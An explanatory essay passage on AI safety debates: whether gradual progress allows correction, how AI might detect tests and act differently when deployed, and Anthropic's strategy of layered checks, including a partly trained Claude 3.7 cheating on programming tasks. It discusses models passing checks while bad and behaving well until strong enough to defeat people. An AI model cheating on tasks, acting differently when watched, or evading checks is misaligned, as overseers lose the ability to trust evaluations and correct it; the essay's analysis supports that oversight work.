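*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI will advance continuously, so people will see many accidents and have more than one chance to get it right before any system is powerful enough to destroy them. A reply below the review objects that applying lessons from these accidents still requires a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes superintelligent, and that nobody can test this theory in advance. Gradual progress makes each untested step smaller, but it helps less if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat people, because its behaviour could then change suddenly even though its abilities had grown slowly.

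Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If two independent tries each have a one in three chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 56%. He expects the series to end when some generation of AI finds a method of alignment that works for all its successors. Errors would then stop compounding as they do in Zhu's argument, but the earlier generations would have to be aligned without that method.

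Kokotajlo also explains that testing an AI system differs from testing a rocket because a rocket can't detect whether a launch is a test. He compares a capable AI system to rocket software with a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 when astronauts are aboard, and whose effects on the rest of the code are unknown. More realistic tests would make the real attempt less of a first try, and extra layers of monitoring could make it less critical.

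### Correction at the laboratories

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a strategy of this kind, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and examine it in many ways for signs of bad goals. If they find any, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep watching the model after release. In an early example, Anthropic found a partly trained version of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting its training.

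In the essay, the author openly gives up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence in a model's safety, and relies instead on about six largely independent checks. The author expects no model of roughly human ability to evade them all at once. If each check missed one bad model in ten, six fully independent checks would all miss only one in a million. As with backup programs, a shared weakness could make the real miss rate far higher.

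Repeating the process may also lead developers to select a model that is good at passing the checks. Suppose the checks together miss 1% of bad models and pass every good one. If 10% of training attempts produce a bad model, about one in 900 of the models that pass will be bad. If 90% do, about one in 12 will be. The confidence that passing the checks justifies therefore depends on how often training goes wrong, which developers don't know. The figures get worse if each adjustment also makes the next bad model harder to catch.

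So far, the record in 2026 supports Shah's view of AI. Laboratories still relied on testing and correction instead of formal guarantees, and people could still respond when something went wrong. But developers discovered some incidents only after they had happened. Correcting a mistake afterwards works only if the damage is limited and the means of correcting it still work.

Zhu's claim about self-improving AI remains untested. AI systems have helped to develop other AI systems, but the self-improvement measured so far has not been self-sustaining. Zhu also said a formal account would probably be unimportant for the safety of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, so the success of correcting errors so far isn't evidence against him.

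*Putting up Bumpers* itself predicts that the strategy will start failing once AI systems reason much better than people do. The author hopes that by then, trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability will be able to do much of the safety research. Zhu gave a 50% chance to something similar when he considered having AI formalise zero-shot reasoning. But he also thought that turning vague philosophical ideas into formal theories was among the hardest tasks to give an AI system. The results would also be hard to check, because no proof checker could verify that a definition of sound reasoning was the right one.
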